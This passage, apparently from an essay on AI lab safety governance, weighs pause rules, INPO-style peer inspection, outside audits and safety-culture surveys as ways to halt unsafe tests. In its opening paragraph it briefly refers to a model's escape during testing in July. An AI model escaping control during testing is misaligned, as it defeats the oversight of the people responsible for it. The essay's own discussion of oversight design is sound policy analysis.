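OpenAI has some of this authority. A board committee can delay a release, and since July severe alerts must lead to a pause unless staff can quickly show that they are false. But delaying a release does little to prevent accidents during testing, and OpenAI's governance framework covers models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. The new pause rule is therefore the more relevant protection against another escape like July's, provided the company continues to enforce it.

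The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. It made out of date the argument in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, published that April, that no institution could make a frontier lab withdraw a model. But an emergency order is a poor substitute for someone inside the lab who can halt an unsafe test.

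### Peer inspection on INPO's model

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that nuclear operators accept INPO's inspections because an accident at one plant could hurt them all and because the industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members. It argues that AI companies share a reputation much as nuclear operators do. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls the companies hostages of one another. That may be true after a catastrophe, but after a smaller accident customers could move to a rival.

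David Victor, who sits on an INPO advisory board, argues for an AI version of INPO in *There's precedent for regulating AI* (L.A. Times, 2026). He would start with a few large US companies. He admits that they won't want to lend out their best engineers or expose trade secrets, and suggests hiring independent engineers at good salaries instead. He also thinks self-regulation needs a government that can credibly threaten something worse, and doubts that Washington still can. The Fable 5 shutdown is some evidence that it can.

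In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of body, modeled on the one that polices Wall Street brokers. According to TechCentral, labs would pay for it and submit models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Passing its tests could later become compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI welcomed the idea.

This body would mainly test finished models, while INPO watches people at work. Hassabis also expects labs to want the "frontier" label that would bring them under review, calling it a "prestige kind of asset". But labs would earn that label by having a powerful model, whereas nuclear executives gained prestige from INPO's rankings by running their plants well. Ranking labs on how they handle alarms and near misses would be closer to what worked in nuclear power.

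### Outside audits

When financial audits work, it is because the law requires companies to open their books, and auditors follow common standards and can be disciplined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI, with four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

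They placed the best practice of January 2026 at the first level and said the top two levels weren't yet feasible. Some of them work for groups that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about the field's limits. The access OpenAI promised METR in November may come closer to the second level.

In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge left open who would pay and how much auditors would see. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test setting. Auditors can more easily check whether alarms work, who can stop a run, and whether staff answered the last alert.

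Outside evaluators can't do their work well if employees are afraid to talk to them. Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, a company should tell its staff what they may say to outside evaluators before inviting the evaluators in.

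### Grading a lab's safety culture

The EU Code calls for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its suggested signs include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk. Another suggested sign is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, which is in effect a safety climate survey. These signs are only examples, so a company can sign the Code without running such a survey.

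Outside ratings depend mostly on what companies write about themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for having a "strong risk culture" because its framework mentioned building risk-aware practices into daily work. Transocean might also have scored well because of its daily cards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also considers whistleblowing policies and companies' answers to a questionnaire. No company scored above a C+ in its December 2025 index.

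A lab could learn more by surveying each team and comparing the answers with how quickly the team responds to alerts and how often it stops a run. Labs have enough small incidents to make this comparison. Teams that file the fewest reports would need a closer look, since they might be either careful or keeping quiet about problems.
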